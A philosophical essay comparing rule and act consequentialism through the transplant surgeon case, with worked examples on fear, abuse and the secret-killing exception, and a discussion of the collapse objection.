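# Rule consequentialism and the refusal to sacrifice one person to save three

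## What it means to judge rules instead of single acts

Rule consequentialists judge whole codes of moral rules by their consequences and hold that an act is morally wrong if the best code forbids it. Like all consequentialists, they start from the goodness and badness of outcomes. According to act consequentialism, the best-known related theory, an act is wrong if some available alternative would have had better consequences. Act consequentialists therefore compare the acts open to the agent directly, without using a code.

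The two theories can imply different verdicts when someone can save three people from death only by killing a fourth, who is innocent and in no danger. Most people think the killing would be wrong, and most also think that three deaths are worse than one. These beliefs are hard to reconcile for anyone who holds that morality is fundamentally about making things go well, because the act most people would refuse to do has the better outcome. Can good consequences still explain the refusal?

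It is hard to see how act consequentialism could justify refusing to kill one person to save three, at least if only the number of deaths is at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* includes a doctor who kills one healthy person for organs that will save five among the stock cases in which the act-by-act theory conflicts with widespread and deeply held beliefs. The theory lacks what philosophers call a constraint, a moral bar on a kind of act, such as killing, that holds even when the act would make the outcome better.

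Rule consequentialists think they can accept constraints and still keep consequences as the foundation. Brad Hooker, the theory's leading contemporary defender, sets out the reasoning in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*. The results would clearly be better if people in general internalised a code that prohibits murder, torture and promise-breaking than if they internalised one without such prohibitions, so the best code contains them. Since the best code determines which acts are wrong, a particular murder can be wrong even when it does somewhat more good than refraining would. Rule consequentialists use consequences to compare codes, and do not appeal to them again to overrule the best code in a particular case.

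### Wrongness, deciding and blame

Consequentialists have found it necessary to separate three questions that ordinary moral talk does not distinguish: what makes an act wrong, how people should decide what to do, and when blame and guilt are in order. They call an answer to the first a criterion of wrongness and an answer to the second a decision procedure. The two are easy to confuse because the act consequentialist criterion, that an act is wrong whenever something better was available, looks like an instruction to work out on each occasion which act would be best and do it.

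Almost no consequentialist recommends that people calculate the consequences of each act before deciding what to do. Hooker (2020) explains why in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. To calculate properly, an agent must know which acts are available and what each might lead to, including how good or bad and how likely each result is. People often lack some of this information, and sometimes nobody could get it. Even when they could, they may lose more by searching for it than they would gain from a better decision. Hooker imagines a commuter who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles and meanwhile loses forty-five minutes every working day by walking. People also make mistakes when they have all the information, especially in a hurry, and they tend to underestimate the size and likelihood of the harm to others from acts that benefit themselves.

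Constant calculation might also weaken trust. Suppose everyone knows that other people's calculations have this bias, and that others will hit, steal, lie or break a promise whenever they have convinced themselves that it is for the best. Sensible people would then spend much of their time and money protecting themselves, and would be slow to rely on anyone's word. Such effects, which arise because people know which rules others accept, are called expectation effects. Their size is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), which Hooker wrote and last revised in 2023, lists D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and the economist John Harsanyi among those who think trust would break down, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who disagree. The case against constant calculation does not depend on who is right, since ignorance, bias and the time and effort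 of calculating would be enough to make it.

Consequentialists of nearly every kind therefore advise people to live by familiar rules, such as not attacking people or stealing from them, keeping promises, telling the truth, taking special care of their own children and friends, and doing some good for others generally. This does not make them all rule consequentialists, because someone can recommend rules for making decisions and still deny that rules have anything to do with what makes an act wrong.

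Hooker gives the example of an employee whose boss asks whether she left work early the day before. She did, and she follows the rule against lying and admits it. The only result is that her boss is annoyed and the two of them get on worse. An act consequentialist can approve of how she decided, but if he judges acts by their actual consequences, he must also say that she acted wrongly, because a lie would have had better consequences. Judging by foreseeable consequences makes such conflicts rarer but does not remove them, since she might have been nearly certain both that the truth would annoy her boss and that she could get away with lying. Rule consequentialism avoids this conflict because the rule against lying that guided her decision also makes her answer right.

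The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls someone who uses rules only in the decision procedure a partial rule consequentialist, and someone who uses them to answer all three questions a full one. Henry Sidgwick held the partial position, also known as the two-level view. So did his pupil G. E. Moore, who warned so strongly against departing from the rules that later writers have classified him both ways. Act and rule consequentialists also pick their rules differently. An act consequentialist asks which decision procedure it would be best for a particular person to have, which could in principle vary from person to person, while a rule consequentialist asks which one it would be best for everyone to have.

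Act consequentialists usually hold that we should blame people exactly when blaming them would do the most good. Someone could therefore follow the recommended decision procedure and find the act with the best consequences, and it would still be an open question whether others should blame her. Hooker grants that this view is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive. He wants to keep the link that John Stuart Mill saw between calling an act wrong and thinking that the agent deserves some kind of punishment, if only from her own conscience. This is one reason he includes rules in the criterion of wrongness and not only in the advice about how to make decisions.

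### From compliance to acceptance to teaching

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley defended judging rules instead of single acts as early as 1712. He wrote that the public good must guide us entirely when we frame the general laws of nature, but not in "the ordinary moral actions of our lives", where we should follow the rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Richard Brandt introduced the terms "act utilitarianism" and "rule utilitarianism" in the late 1950s. Utilitarians are consequentialists who count only well-being as good and give equal benefits or harms equal weight, no matter who receives them. Before Brandt, writers such as Mill had applied the test of utility sometimes to acts and sometimes to rules, and scholars still disagree about which Mill meant.

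Judging rules by their consequences requires deciding what the consequences of a rule are. Early versions of the theory, including John Austin's in 1832 and Brandt's own in 1959, focused on compliance, holding that the best rules are those that would do the most good if people obeyed them. Compliance accounts for the main benefit of a rule against killing, which is that people do not kill. But a rule has effects beyond obedience, because people who have it believe in it, it shapes what they want, and others know that they have it.

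Rule consequentialists therefore turned to acceptance, or internalisation, which means having a rule as part of one's character and conscience. Accepting a rule can have effects that no act of compliance produces. Timothy Miller, in *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2020), recalls Hooker's example of a rule that endorses retaliation if one is attacked. If the rule is well enough known to deter every attacker, nobody ever has to retaliate, so the whole benefit comes from people accepting the rule rather than complying with it.

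The hidden effects can also be bad. Hooker supposes, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, that people would always comply with the rule "maximise the good" only if they became completely impartial, and that they could be made impartial only by weakening their love of family and friends until they cared equally, and only a little, about everyone. Compliance would then be perfect, but life would lose most of its charm, and someone who looked only at compliance would miss that loss.

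Judging a rule by the effects of its acceptance, rather than of compliance alone, matters a good deal for the refusal to kill. If only compliance counts, a rule that permits killing one person to save three is judged almost entirely by the lives saved and the lives taken. If acceptance counts, the judgment also includes what it would be like to live among people who are ready to kill on those terms. Brandt and Harsanyi both gave weight to such effects, particularly the assurance and incentives that a shared code provides.

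From the 1960s onwards, Brandt also insisted that an assessment of a code should include the burden of getting people to accept it. Long codes take more learning than short ones, and codes that demand large sacrifices for strangers go against human nature. A code that would be better once in place may therefore be worse overall than a simpler one when this burden is counted.

But how hard a code is to teach depends on what its pupils already believe. A code without sexist rules would be hard to teach to people raised to believe that women should be subservient to men, and it would be odd if that difficulty counted in favour of the sexist rules. Hooker also wants the theory to yield the same code for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, although a non-racist code would have met much more resistance where a racist one was already in place. He therefore imagines that the pupils are children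 who have no moral code yet and who begin with a strong natural preference for themselves and a few others. Some rule consequentialists disagree and would let the best code vary from one society to another.

More recently, Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller have proposed assessing the teaching itself. On their formulation, an act is wrong if it violates the code that would yield the greatest expected value if everybody were taught it. Timothy Miller argues that this differs from the acceptance formulation, even when the latter counts the burden of teaching, because the two make different assumptions. Hooker assumes that a large share of people have accepted the code, works out how good that would be, and separately subtracts the burden of getting them to accept it. A teaching theorist assumes only that everybody is taught the code, and has to predict how many will take it to heart,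 how many will learn a garbled version and how many will remain indifferent.

One advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance on an acceptance rate, the share of people who are supposed to accept the code. Everyone also knows about a code that everyone learns, and many philosophers think a moral code should be fit to be public knowledge. Timothy Miller sees a further advantage in teachers' ability to impress some rules on their pupils more deeply than others. The pupils may then develop a conscience that makes finer distinctions than any list of rules.

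### Hooker's definition, clause by clause

Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) has been the reference point for much of this discussion. His definition is an acceptance formulation that includes the burdens of teaching the rules. The ideal code is the one whose internalisation by the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, has the greatest expected value, and an act is wrong if that code forbids it. Value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

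Hooker speaks of an *overwhelming majority* because, if everybody accepted and obeyed the code, rules about punishment would be of little use but would still take effort to teach. The code would therefore omit them, leaving people with no guidance about wrongdoers. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, put the figure at about 90 per cent. *Everywhere* means that this share of each social and economic group in every society is to internalise the code, so the burden of instilling a demanding rule about helping others includes that of instilling it in the poor. The restriction to *each new generation* keeps past indoctrination out of the calculation, as explained above. It does not extend to future people whose nature has been altered by genetic engineering or similar technology, because the burden of learning the code might be quite different for them.

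*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3, the expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. Hooker prefers expected value to actual value because he ties wrongness to blame. He imagines a society that relaxes its sexual prohibitions to give people more pleasure. A terrible disease that nobody predicted then spreads through the population. The old rules would have been better, but it would be absurd to blame people for not having followed them. Hooker does not settle whose estimates of probability should count, whether the agent's own, the experts' or somebody else's.

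The *priority for the worst off* is optional, and the theory without it is rule utilitarianism. Including it means that a code that leaves a minority in misery can rank below one that produces less total well-being. If two codes are equally good as far as anyone can tell, the one closer to conventional morality ranks higher, on the ground that large social changes have unexpected effects, which are usually bad.

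Hooker (2026), in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, considers arguments for rule consequentialism from sources as different as divine command theory and the idea that morality is a social practice with a purpose. Harsanyi argued for it by asking what people would choose if they knew nothing specific about themselves and so could not favour their own position. Hooker himself defends the theory because he thinks it does better than its rivals at matching the moral convictions people are most confident in, and at finding a single impartial principle behind them. One conviction it has to match is that one may not kill an innocent person merely because doing so would produce slightly more good overall.

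### Three defences of the refusal

Suppose someone refuses to kill one person to save three others, and the three die. A rule consequentialist will say that she was right because the best code requires her to refuse. The deaths are a loss, but more would be lost if people generally accepted a code that allowed such killings.

An act consequentialist who believes in rules can say that a woman who refuses to kill one person to save three acted on a good policy, one he would not want her to give up. But he cannot guarantee that her refusal was right. If the killing would have had better consequences, she did the wrong thing out of an admirable disposition.

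Many non-consequentialist philosophers would say that both defences give the wrong reason for her refusal. In their view, she was right to refuse because of what she owed the one person, and she would have owed it to him whatever the best code permitted.

The three views recommend much the same conduct in everyday life, so we have to change the facts to see how they differ. The rule consequentialist would have to reconsider if it turned out that people could easily learn a rule permitting such killings and live under it without fear or abuse. The act consequentialist would have to reconsider if this one killing had no bad effects beyond the death itself, even if a general rule permitting it would be disastrous. Neither discovery would change the mind of someone who thinks the answer depends on what she owed the person she refused to kill.

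## A surgeon, one healthy patient and three who are dying

A surgeon has three patients who will die today without a transplant. One needs a heart, one a pair of lungs and one a liver. A healthy young man is at the clinic for a check-up, and his blood type matches theirs. The surgeon's transplants always work. She asks him whether he would give up his organs for the three, and he declines. If she kills him anyway and transplants his organs, the three will live. Otherwise he will live and they will die.

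The case grew out of a puzzle about scarce medicine. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined doctors who are about to give a patient the massive dose of a drug that he needs to survive. Five more patients then arrive, and each needs only a fifth of that dose. Most people agree that the doctors should, with regret, let the one die and treat the five. Foot asked why doctors may not also kill one person to save several, either to obtain "spare parts for grafting on to those who need them" or to make a serum from his body.

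The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the surgeon's case its standard form in 1976. Thomson (1985) retold it at greater length in *The Trolley Problem*, with five patients, two of whom need a lung each, two a kidney each and one a heart. The healthy young man answers the surgeon's request with "Sorry. I deeply sympathize, but no." Everyone Thomson had asked about the case thought the surgeon must not operate. When John Mikhail later put it to a diverse group of subjects, 92 per cent said the transplant would be wrong.

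Foot explained the difference by distinguishing a duty to help people from a duty not to injure them. Doctors who divide the drug are choosing between helping one person and helping five, so they may help the five. Doctors who kill for organs injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter. Foot thought this holds even where the duty to help is strongest, since a parent may not murder someone to bring food to their starving children. She also considered someone who is about to feed a beggar but then lets him die because medical researchers need bodies. This person only withholds help, but Foot presumed that we would still say this breaches the duty not to injure.

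This explanation does not depend on what would happen if surgeons in general were ready to kill for organs, but a rule consequentialist has to derive the same verdict from those consequences.

### Why act consequentialists favour the killing

An act consequentialist can begin by denying that the killing would have the better outcome. If the public found out, people who needed a doctor might be too frightened to see one, and some of them would die. A surgeon who cannot rule this out risks many lives to save three, and in any real hospital that risk is probably enough to make the operation wrong.

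But this reply relies on effects outside the operating theatre, and philosophers can change the story to remove them. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, reproduces a version by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong which adds that the recipients will emerge healthy and that the source of the organs will remain secret. An act consequentialist must then conclude that the surgeon is required, not just permitted, to kill the young man, because one death is a better outcome than three.

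Some act consequentialists accept this and deny that it damages their theory. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, R. M. Hare defended a two-level view on which good people are those who have firmly absorbed principles that lead them to the right act on nearly all the occasions they will actually meet. On a highly unusual occasion it might take a bad person to do the right thing, but Hare did not think this was an argument against act utilitarianism.

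Rule consequentialists want to say that the surgeon is right to refuse. To justify this, they have to look at what would happen if people accepted a code that allowed such killings, because in the story this one killing would have better consequences than refusing.

### Two codes for surgeons

Suppose two moral codes differ in a single rule. The strict code forbids surgeons to kill their patients. The permissive code allows a surgeon to kill one healthy patient whenever his organs will save three others. To choose between the codes, a rule consequentialist compares what life would be like if the overwhelming majority of each new generation, surgeons and patients alike, internalised one or the other.

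The advantage of the permissive code is that each time a surgeon uses the permission, two more people survive than would have under the strict code. People with failing organs would also have better prospects, and would know it. The advantage may be a little smaller than the count suggests, because a transplant does not restore perfect health. The philosopher Allan Gibbard mentions in his London Review of Books article on Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* that a utilitarian can say surviving unscathed is better than surviving by means of a transplant.

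But the permissive code would also make people afraid. The young man in Thomson's story was healthy, and his refusal did not protect him. Under this code, every healthy person in a waiting room would know that the surgeon might be looking for a match. In Gibbard's summary of the rule utilitarian argument, general acceptance of a rule that let people kill for body parts "would spread terror and foster abuse". Parfit made a similar argument from anxiety and mistrust. Suikkanen (2024), in *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, draws on him to claim that the ideal code forbids the operation because people would otherwise become too anxious to visit a doctor. Even John Harris, who argues in *Survival Lottery* for a public lottery to choose whom to kill, grants that doctors who seized passers-by would cause terror and distress.

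Some people would be too frightened to go to a hospital, and some of them would die of treatable conditions. Others would go and be miserable. Both are expectation effects, since they come from what patients know about surgeons and would occur even in a year when no surgeon killed anyone. The strict code also has expectation effects, but good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shelly Kagan's observation that merely thinking about a set of rules might reassure people and so add to their happiness. Under the strict code, everyone who visits a doctor has this reassurance, including the vast majority whom no surgeon would have selected.

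A permission to kill also invites abuse. Whoever judges when the conditions hold may have her own reasons for wanting a particular patient to live. The surgeon may have a friend on the waiting list, or someone who gives money to the hospital, and even a well-meaning surgeon could convince herself that the conditions are met. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker observes that voters tend to think the party whose policies favour them is also best for everybody else. He takes this as strong evidence that attempts at impartial calculation regularly go wrong. An unbiased surgeon may also misjudge how many patients the organs will save.

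Finally, the permissive rule is harder to teach than the short, strict one. It has conditions, and teachers would have to make surgeons willing to cut up a healthy person who has asked them not to, without making them any less careful of their other patients. Hare doubted that educators can shape human nature so precisely. To get pupils to do the best act in a rare case, they have to add clauses to the pupils' principles, and those clauses may mislead the pupils in much more common cases. He was explaining why act utilitarians should teach simple principles, but a rule consequentialist can use the same observation to explain why the simple principle belongs in the ideal code.

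The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how such costs can reverse a ranking. Code A is simple and undemanding, and its acceptance would be worth *n*. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and its acceptance would be worth *n* + 5. Getting a new generation to internalise the code costs 1 for A and 7 for B. The totals are *n* − 1 for A and *n* − 2 for B, so A is better overall, although B would be better if internalising the codes cost nothing. The permissive code for surgeons could lose to the strict one in the same way, even if it caused no fear.

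### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The permissive code would give a country's surgeons ten opportunities a year to kill one patient and save three, for a net gain of 20 lives. Each year 100,000 people in that country need hospital treatment, and a quarter of those who stay away die as a result. If the code led more than 80 patients a year to stay away, the resulting deaths would outnumber the 20 lives gained.

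If a share *s* of the 100,000 stays away, the number of extra deaths is

100,000 × *s* × 0.25 = 25,000*s*.

This equals 20 when *s* is 20 ÷ 25,000, or 0.08 per cent. At that rate, 80 people stay away and 20 of them die, which cancels the gain. If more than 80 stay away, the strict code saves more lives.

Abuse would lower the threshold. If surgeons misused the permission ten times a year, each time killing someone whose organs saved nobody, half the gain would disappear, and only 40 absent patients would cancel the rest. The misery of the patients who do come also counts. If each of the 20 extra survivors would have lived another forty years, the permissive code adds 800 years of life, or about 292,000 days, which is just under three days for each of the 100,000 patients. If being a patient under such a code were as bad for each of them as losing three days of life, the code would do no net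 good even if they all came for treatment.

The strict code wins easily on these figures, but winning would be much harder on others. The share of patients staying away that cancels the gain is 2*k* ÷ (*N* × *d*), where *k* is the number of opportunities a year, *N* is the number of people who need treatment and *d* is the fraction of absent patients who die. The table keeps *N* at 100,000 and varies *k* and *d*.

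| Opportunities a year | Deaths among those who stay away | Net lives gained by the killings | Absent patients needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4 | 20 | 80 (0.08%) |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2,000 (2%) |
| 100 | 1 in 4 | 200 | 800 (0.8%) |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 20,000 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 (8%) |

With a hundred opportunities a year and a low death rate among those who stay away, a fifth of all patients would have to avoid hospitals before the strict code saved more lives. If fewer did, and surgeons were honest, allowing the killings would save more lives. The formula is also too simple, because it treats the number of opportunities as fixed. A healthy person who stays at home cannot become a donor, so widespread fear would reduce the gain from the killings as well as cause more deaths.

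In the original example surgeons kill ten people a year. If all ten came from among the 100,000 patients, each patient would face a risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone with a one in four chance of dying without treatment would be foolish to avoid hospital because of that. But a healthy person deciding whether to have a check-up has little to gain from the visit, and he is the sort of person whose organs a surgeon could use. The people most likely to stay away are therefore those for whom staying away is least dangerous, at least in the short run. A death rate of 1 in 100 may be more realistic for them than 1 in 4, and that makes the permissive code look better than it did in the first calculation.

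A rule consequentialist who condemns the killing therefore relies on factual claims about how often such opportunities arise, how people react to a small risk of a terrible death, and how much good hospitals do. These claims may well be true, but she could be wrong about them, and someone who accepts Foot's explanation does not need them.

### Fear as an effect of the rule

Act consequentialists count fear too, but they cannot use it to condemn the killing, even if fear is what makes the permissive code worse. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, explains the difference with the example of promises. Act utilitarians would allow people to break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good than keeping it. An act utilitarian assessing a single broken promise can count the damage that this one act does to general trust, but that damage is normally quite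 small.

A rule utilitarian has to ask what would happen if everyone knew that people may break their promises under certain conditions. People would be less sure what to expect of one another and would feel insecure about the future. They would also be less willing to do useful things now in return for a promised reward later. Harsanyi thinks a rule utilitarian must weigh these losses against the direct benefits of breaking promises in those cases. He always assumes that everyone knows the rule, because he believes anyone could in principle work out which rule is best.

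The same reasoning applies to hospitals. Patients would be afraid because of what surgeons were ready to do, and one more killing or one refusal that nobody hears about would not change that fear. The fear therefore cancels out when an act consequentialist compares this surgeon's two options, and it matters only when comparing codes. As Suikkanen observes, the surgeon's operation would have the better consequences no matter how many other surgeons were doing the same.

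Harsanyi gave a related example about voting. Suppose that 1,000 people strongly favour a measure, that 800 will vote against it, and that voting is slightly inconvenient. An act utilitarian who favours the measure will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, because only then would her vote decide the result. That is extremely unlikely, so most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians must choose one policy for all supporters, and they choose that everyone votes. Harsanyi thought this advantage of rule utilitarianism less important than its effects on expectations and incentives. But in voting, as in the surgeon's case, people who judge each act separately can lose something valuable even if each of them is right about the consequences of her own act.

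Rule consequentialists can deal quite easily with a complication that Thomson added, because the fear is about what surgeons are allowed to do. Suppose the surgeon herself caused her patients' illnesses. She was overworked and carelessly gave them a chemical that destroyed one patient's heart, another's lungs and another's kidneys. If they now die, she will have killed them. In a worse version, she poisoned them deliberately because they had named her in their wills, and now she repents. Thomson thinks that she plainly may not cut up the young man even then. This is a problem for the idea that the surgeon may not operate because killing is worse than letting die, since this surgeon will have killed three people if she does nothing and only one if she operates.

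Rule consequentialists do not have to decide whether a surgeon who made her three patients ill would have killed them if she let them die. The healthy man in the waiting room is in the same danger whether bad luck or the surgeon made the other patients ill. A code that let surgeons kill to repair their own errors would also do little to reassure patients, because it would permit killing most often by the surgeons who made the most errors.

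### Would trust really break down?

Hodgson and Harsanyi expected trust to break down among people who judged each act by its consequences, while Peter Singer and David Lewis did not. Hodgson's argument concerned truth-telling and promises. He considered a society in which everyone always does what has the best consequences and knows that everyone else does too. In such a society, telling the truth often has the best consequences only if the hearer expects it, but the hearer will expect it only if telling it has the best consequences. Because each condition depends on the other, the speaker has no reason to tell the truth. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a book chapter that discusses Hodgson, Gibbard and Lewis, similarly argues that there is no consistent way to describe an ideal act-utilitarian society that includes a publicity condition.

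One reason to doubt Hodgson's conclusion is that the same circle can sustain trust. If people already expect the truth from one another, telling it usually has the best consequences, and every honest answer confirms the expectation. The argument shows that a society of perfect calculators could not reason its way to trust if it started with none, but not that it would lose trust it already had.

Hodgson's circle hardly arises in a hospital, because a surgeon who refrains from killing a patient benefits him whether or not he expected her to. Surgeons who counted every consequence would also count the fear they caused, so they would have good reason to avoid any killing that might become known. And a patient who thought only about his own chances might not be afraid at all. In the worked example, surgeons kill ten people a year and save thirty, so someone who did not know whether he would be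 healthy or ill would be three times as likely to be saved by them as killed.

Still, most people do not think about their own violent death in this way. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* Hooker writes that we need "firm assurances" that others will not physically attack us. A surgeon who promises to kill her patients only when it is for the best does not give them that assurance. People who could tolerate an occasional lie from a friend might not tolerate even a very small chance of being killed by their doctor. The 80 frightened patients in the worked example are less than a thousandth of those who need treatment. The permissive code could therefore fail even if Singer and Lewis were right that trust in general would survive.

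### Whose fear counts, and how to measure it

The rule consequentialist argument has a further difficulty. People today are horrified by the idea of surgeons who kill for organs, but they grew up with the strict rule. Hooker does not count the difficulty of overcoming sexist beliefs in favour of sexist rules. To be consistent, he cannot count today's horror against the permissive code to the extent that it comes from a prior belief that such killings are wrong. The argument should rest on how frightened people would be if they had learned the permissive code as children.

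Patients would surely feel some fear, since the fear of being cut up doesn't depend on moral education. But people get used to dangers they have grown up with, and patients who had always known that surgeons kill a few people a year might think about it as rarely as drivers think about crashes. The fear that a rule consequentialist can count is therefore probably smaller than the reaction the story provokes in its readers, though it is hard to say how much smaller.

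This limits what evidence about trust can establish. For example, if many people left an organ donor register after learning that transplant doctors had broken the rules, that would suggest that distrust of transplant medicine can spread quickly. But people can leave a donor register without risking their own lives, as they would by avoiding hospitals. The doctors in such a scandal have also broken the code that their patients rely on, while surgeons who killed under the permissive code would be following it.

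Experiments can come closer to measuring expectation effects by testing whether people place more trust in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for several than in someone who would do it. Participants then respond to a person's principles, as patients under the permissive code would. But preferring one stranger to another in an experiment is different from deciding whether to see a doctor about chest pain. Mikhail's finding that 92 per cent of people think the transplant wrong is evidence about their moral beliefs, which they could hold without being any more afraid of hospitals. All of these people also learned the strict rule as children.

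A rule consequentialist has to guess from such evidence what share of patients would stay away. If the killings would save only 20 lives a year on balance, a rough guess is enough, because it would take few frightened people to cancel the gain. If the killings would save hundreds, and most of those who stayed away would come to no harm, she would need to know much more about how people brought up under the permissive code would behave.

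## A surgeon whose killing would stay secret

Suppose nobody would ever find out. The healthy young man has told no one that he is at the clinic, the surgeon can make his death look like a burst blood vessel in the brain, and the three people who receive his organs will believe he had agreed to be a donor. The main objection to a code that lets surgeons kill was the fear it would cause, and this killing would frighten nobody. One could therefore keep the strict rule against surgeons killing their patients but add an exception for a killing that will save three others and stay secret.

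If the surgeon can be certain that the killing will stay secret, an act consequentialist has to approve of it. A rule consequentialist who wants to condemn it has to explain why the best code would not include an exception for such cases. It is hard to see at first how permitting an act that does more good than harm could make a code worse.

### Amending the rule case by case

The collapse objection is that this exception does belong in the best code, along with so many others that the code ends up requiring exactly what act consequentialism requires. J. J. C. Smart gave an early version in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He was thinking of rule utilitarians such as Stephen Toulmin, who allow people to judge a case on its merits when two rules conflict. If one of the rules is to do whatever has the best consequences, it will conflict with the rule against killing whenever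 a killing would do the most good, and the agent will have to judge the case on its merits, just as an act utilitarian would.

A rule utilitarian can escape this by leaving that rule out of the code. David Lyons's argument in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) is harder to escape, because it begins with ordinary rules. Smart summarised it in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), a book he wrote with Bernard Williams.

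In the surgeon's case, the argument starts from the rule that surgeons must not kill their patients. We look for a situation in which breaking the rule would have better consequences than keeping it, and the secret killing that saves three is one. This is evidence that the rule needs amending, so we add an exception for such killings. Surgeons who follow the amended rule will do more good in this situation and act as before in every other, so the amended rule has better consequences than the original. Then we look for another such situation. A secret killing might save only two people, or only one if the patient killed had a week to live. Each of these gets an exception too. We can stop only when breaking the rule would never do more good, and by then the rule requires surgeons to kill in exactly the cases in which act utilitarianism does. Rule consequentialism and act utilitarianism have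 become extensionally equivalent, which means that they give the same verdict in every case, even if for different reasons.

Some rules seem to resist this treatment because their point depends on what many people do. A few people can walk across a lawn without harming it, but the grass will die if everyone does. A rule utilitarian therefore seems to have to forbid everyone to walk on it, while an act utilitarian lets the first few people cross. Lyons replied that the description of an act should include other people's conduct. Walking on the grass when hardly anyone else has done so is then a different kind of act from walking on it after many others have, so a rule can permit the first and forbid the second. In the same way, the surgeons' rule could permit secret killings only while they are too rare for anyone to notice a pattern. Brody (1967), in *The equivalence of act and rule utilitarianism*,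 argued against Lyons that important differences between the two theories remain even when we take other people's conduct into account.

Smart thought the argument could go further, because however many exceptions a rule has, a situation may arise that nobody foresaw. The only rule certain to agree with act utilitarianism in all such situations is the act utilitarian principle itself. He concluded that an adequate rule utilitarianism would have a single rule, "maximize probable benefit", and would be act utilitarianism under another name.

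If either version of the objection is sound, rule consequentialism has a serious problem. It would be more complicated than act consequentialism yet give the same verdicts, including approval of the secret killing.

### Which theory the argument defeats

Smart thought Lyons was attacking the kind of rule utilitarianism that Smart called Kantian. On this view, we judge an act by what would happen if everyone did the same in like circumstances, whether or not anyone has ever adopted a rule to that effect. Nobody has to learn such rules, remember them or trust other people with them, so we can add exceptions without limit. An exception improves a rule if it does some good in even one case.

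The argument therefore works against theories that rank rules only by the consequences of compliance, as early rule utilitarians did. It doesn't work in the same way against a theory that judges acts by the rules a society actually has, because those rules don't change just because someone thinks of a better one.

Even for compliance theories, the equivalence depends on treating other people's conduct as part of the circumstances. A later paper by Lyons, *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism*, shows what this leaves out with an example adapted from one of Gibbard's. Alice and Barbara improvise together. The music is best when Alice sings high and Barbara sings low, and merely good when they swap parts. If Barbara is singing high, Alice does best to sing low, and if Alice is singing low, Barbara does best to sing high. Each then does what act utilitarianism requires, given what the other is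 doing, yet they miss the best result. A rule that gave Alice the high part would achieve it, but Lyons's method of amending rules would not, because it would require each singer to fit in with whatever the other was doing.

The example shows why somemight assess rules for a group of people together. It does not yet give the surgeon a reason to spare the young man, because surgeons who all followed the rule about secret killings perfectly would save more people than surgeons who never killed.

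### Teaching the exception to everyone

Most rule consequentialists now judge a code by the effects of people accepting it or being taught it, rather than complying with it. An exception therefore belongs in the ideal code only if including it would make the code better once people generally accepted it. Teachers would have to teach the exception for secret killings to future surgeons and to everyone who might become their patient.

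If people in general accepted an exception for secret killings, the young man would know when he came for his check-up that a conscientious surgeon considers herself free to kill someone like him if nobody will find out. Even if each killing stayed secret, patients would be afraid because they would know what surgeons were prepared to do. Secrecy therefore removes the fear when we consider this one killing alone, but not when we consider general acceptance of the exception.

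A rule that let surgeons kill secretly might well cause more fear than one that let them kill openly. If surgeons killed openly, hospitals could publish the number of killings each year, and patients might be reassured to see how small it was, but nobody could publish the number of secret killings. Relatives could suspect foul play after any unexpected death on the operating table. A death certificate would not rule it out, because a surgeon who accepted the exception would also have to be willing to falsify the certificate. The code would therefore need exceptions to its rules against lying and forgery too, and everybody would have to learn those as well.

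A further amendment that let surgeons kill secretly, provided that nobody had learned of the exception, could not make the code better. An exception that nobody has learned cannot guide anybody, so it would have no effects as part of an accepted code.

The second part of the reply concerns temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule with many exceptions gives people too many opportunities to convince themselves that one applies when they merely stand to gain from breaking the rule. Secrecy makes this worse, because a surgeon who must hide her plan cannot ask a colleague whether she has misread the tissue match or is favoring one of the three patients out of affection.

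Honest surgeons would make mistakes too, and even a low rate of error can do great harm if genuine opportunities are rare. Suppose surgeons consider using the exception 10,000 times and its conditions hold on ten of those occasions. They recognise all ten, but they also wrongly judge that the conditions hold in one percent of the other cases. They will then kill ten people whose organs save thirty, and about a hundred more whose deaths save nobody. The exception would end far more lives than it saved, even if no patient were afraid.

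Hooker makes a similar point by comparing two ways of making decisions. One leads to 990 acts that each do the most good possible and ten that are disastrous. The other leads to 1,000 acts that are all slightly worse than the best available. The second could easily do more good overall. Likewise, a code can be better without an exception that would have done good in a particular case. Lyons himself came to think that this might be true of character. In the later paper, he suggests that firmly honest people may do more good in the long run than people who conform perfectly to act utilitarianism, because others find it easier to cooperate with them. He adds that his examples establish only that this is possible.

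The third part of the reply is that long codes are hard to teach. Nobody could learn a separate clause for every situation, so amendments have to stop well before the code matches act consequentialism. This answers the general charge of collapse well, but it has less force against a single exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that moral education proceeds in stages, and that the code to assess is the one people have at the end, which can be more elaborate than what we teach small children. Medical students can learn the names of the cranial nerves, so they could also learn a clause about secret killings. If the clause does not belong in the code, the main reasons are the fear it would cause and how surgeons would use it.

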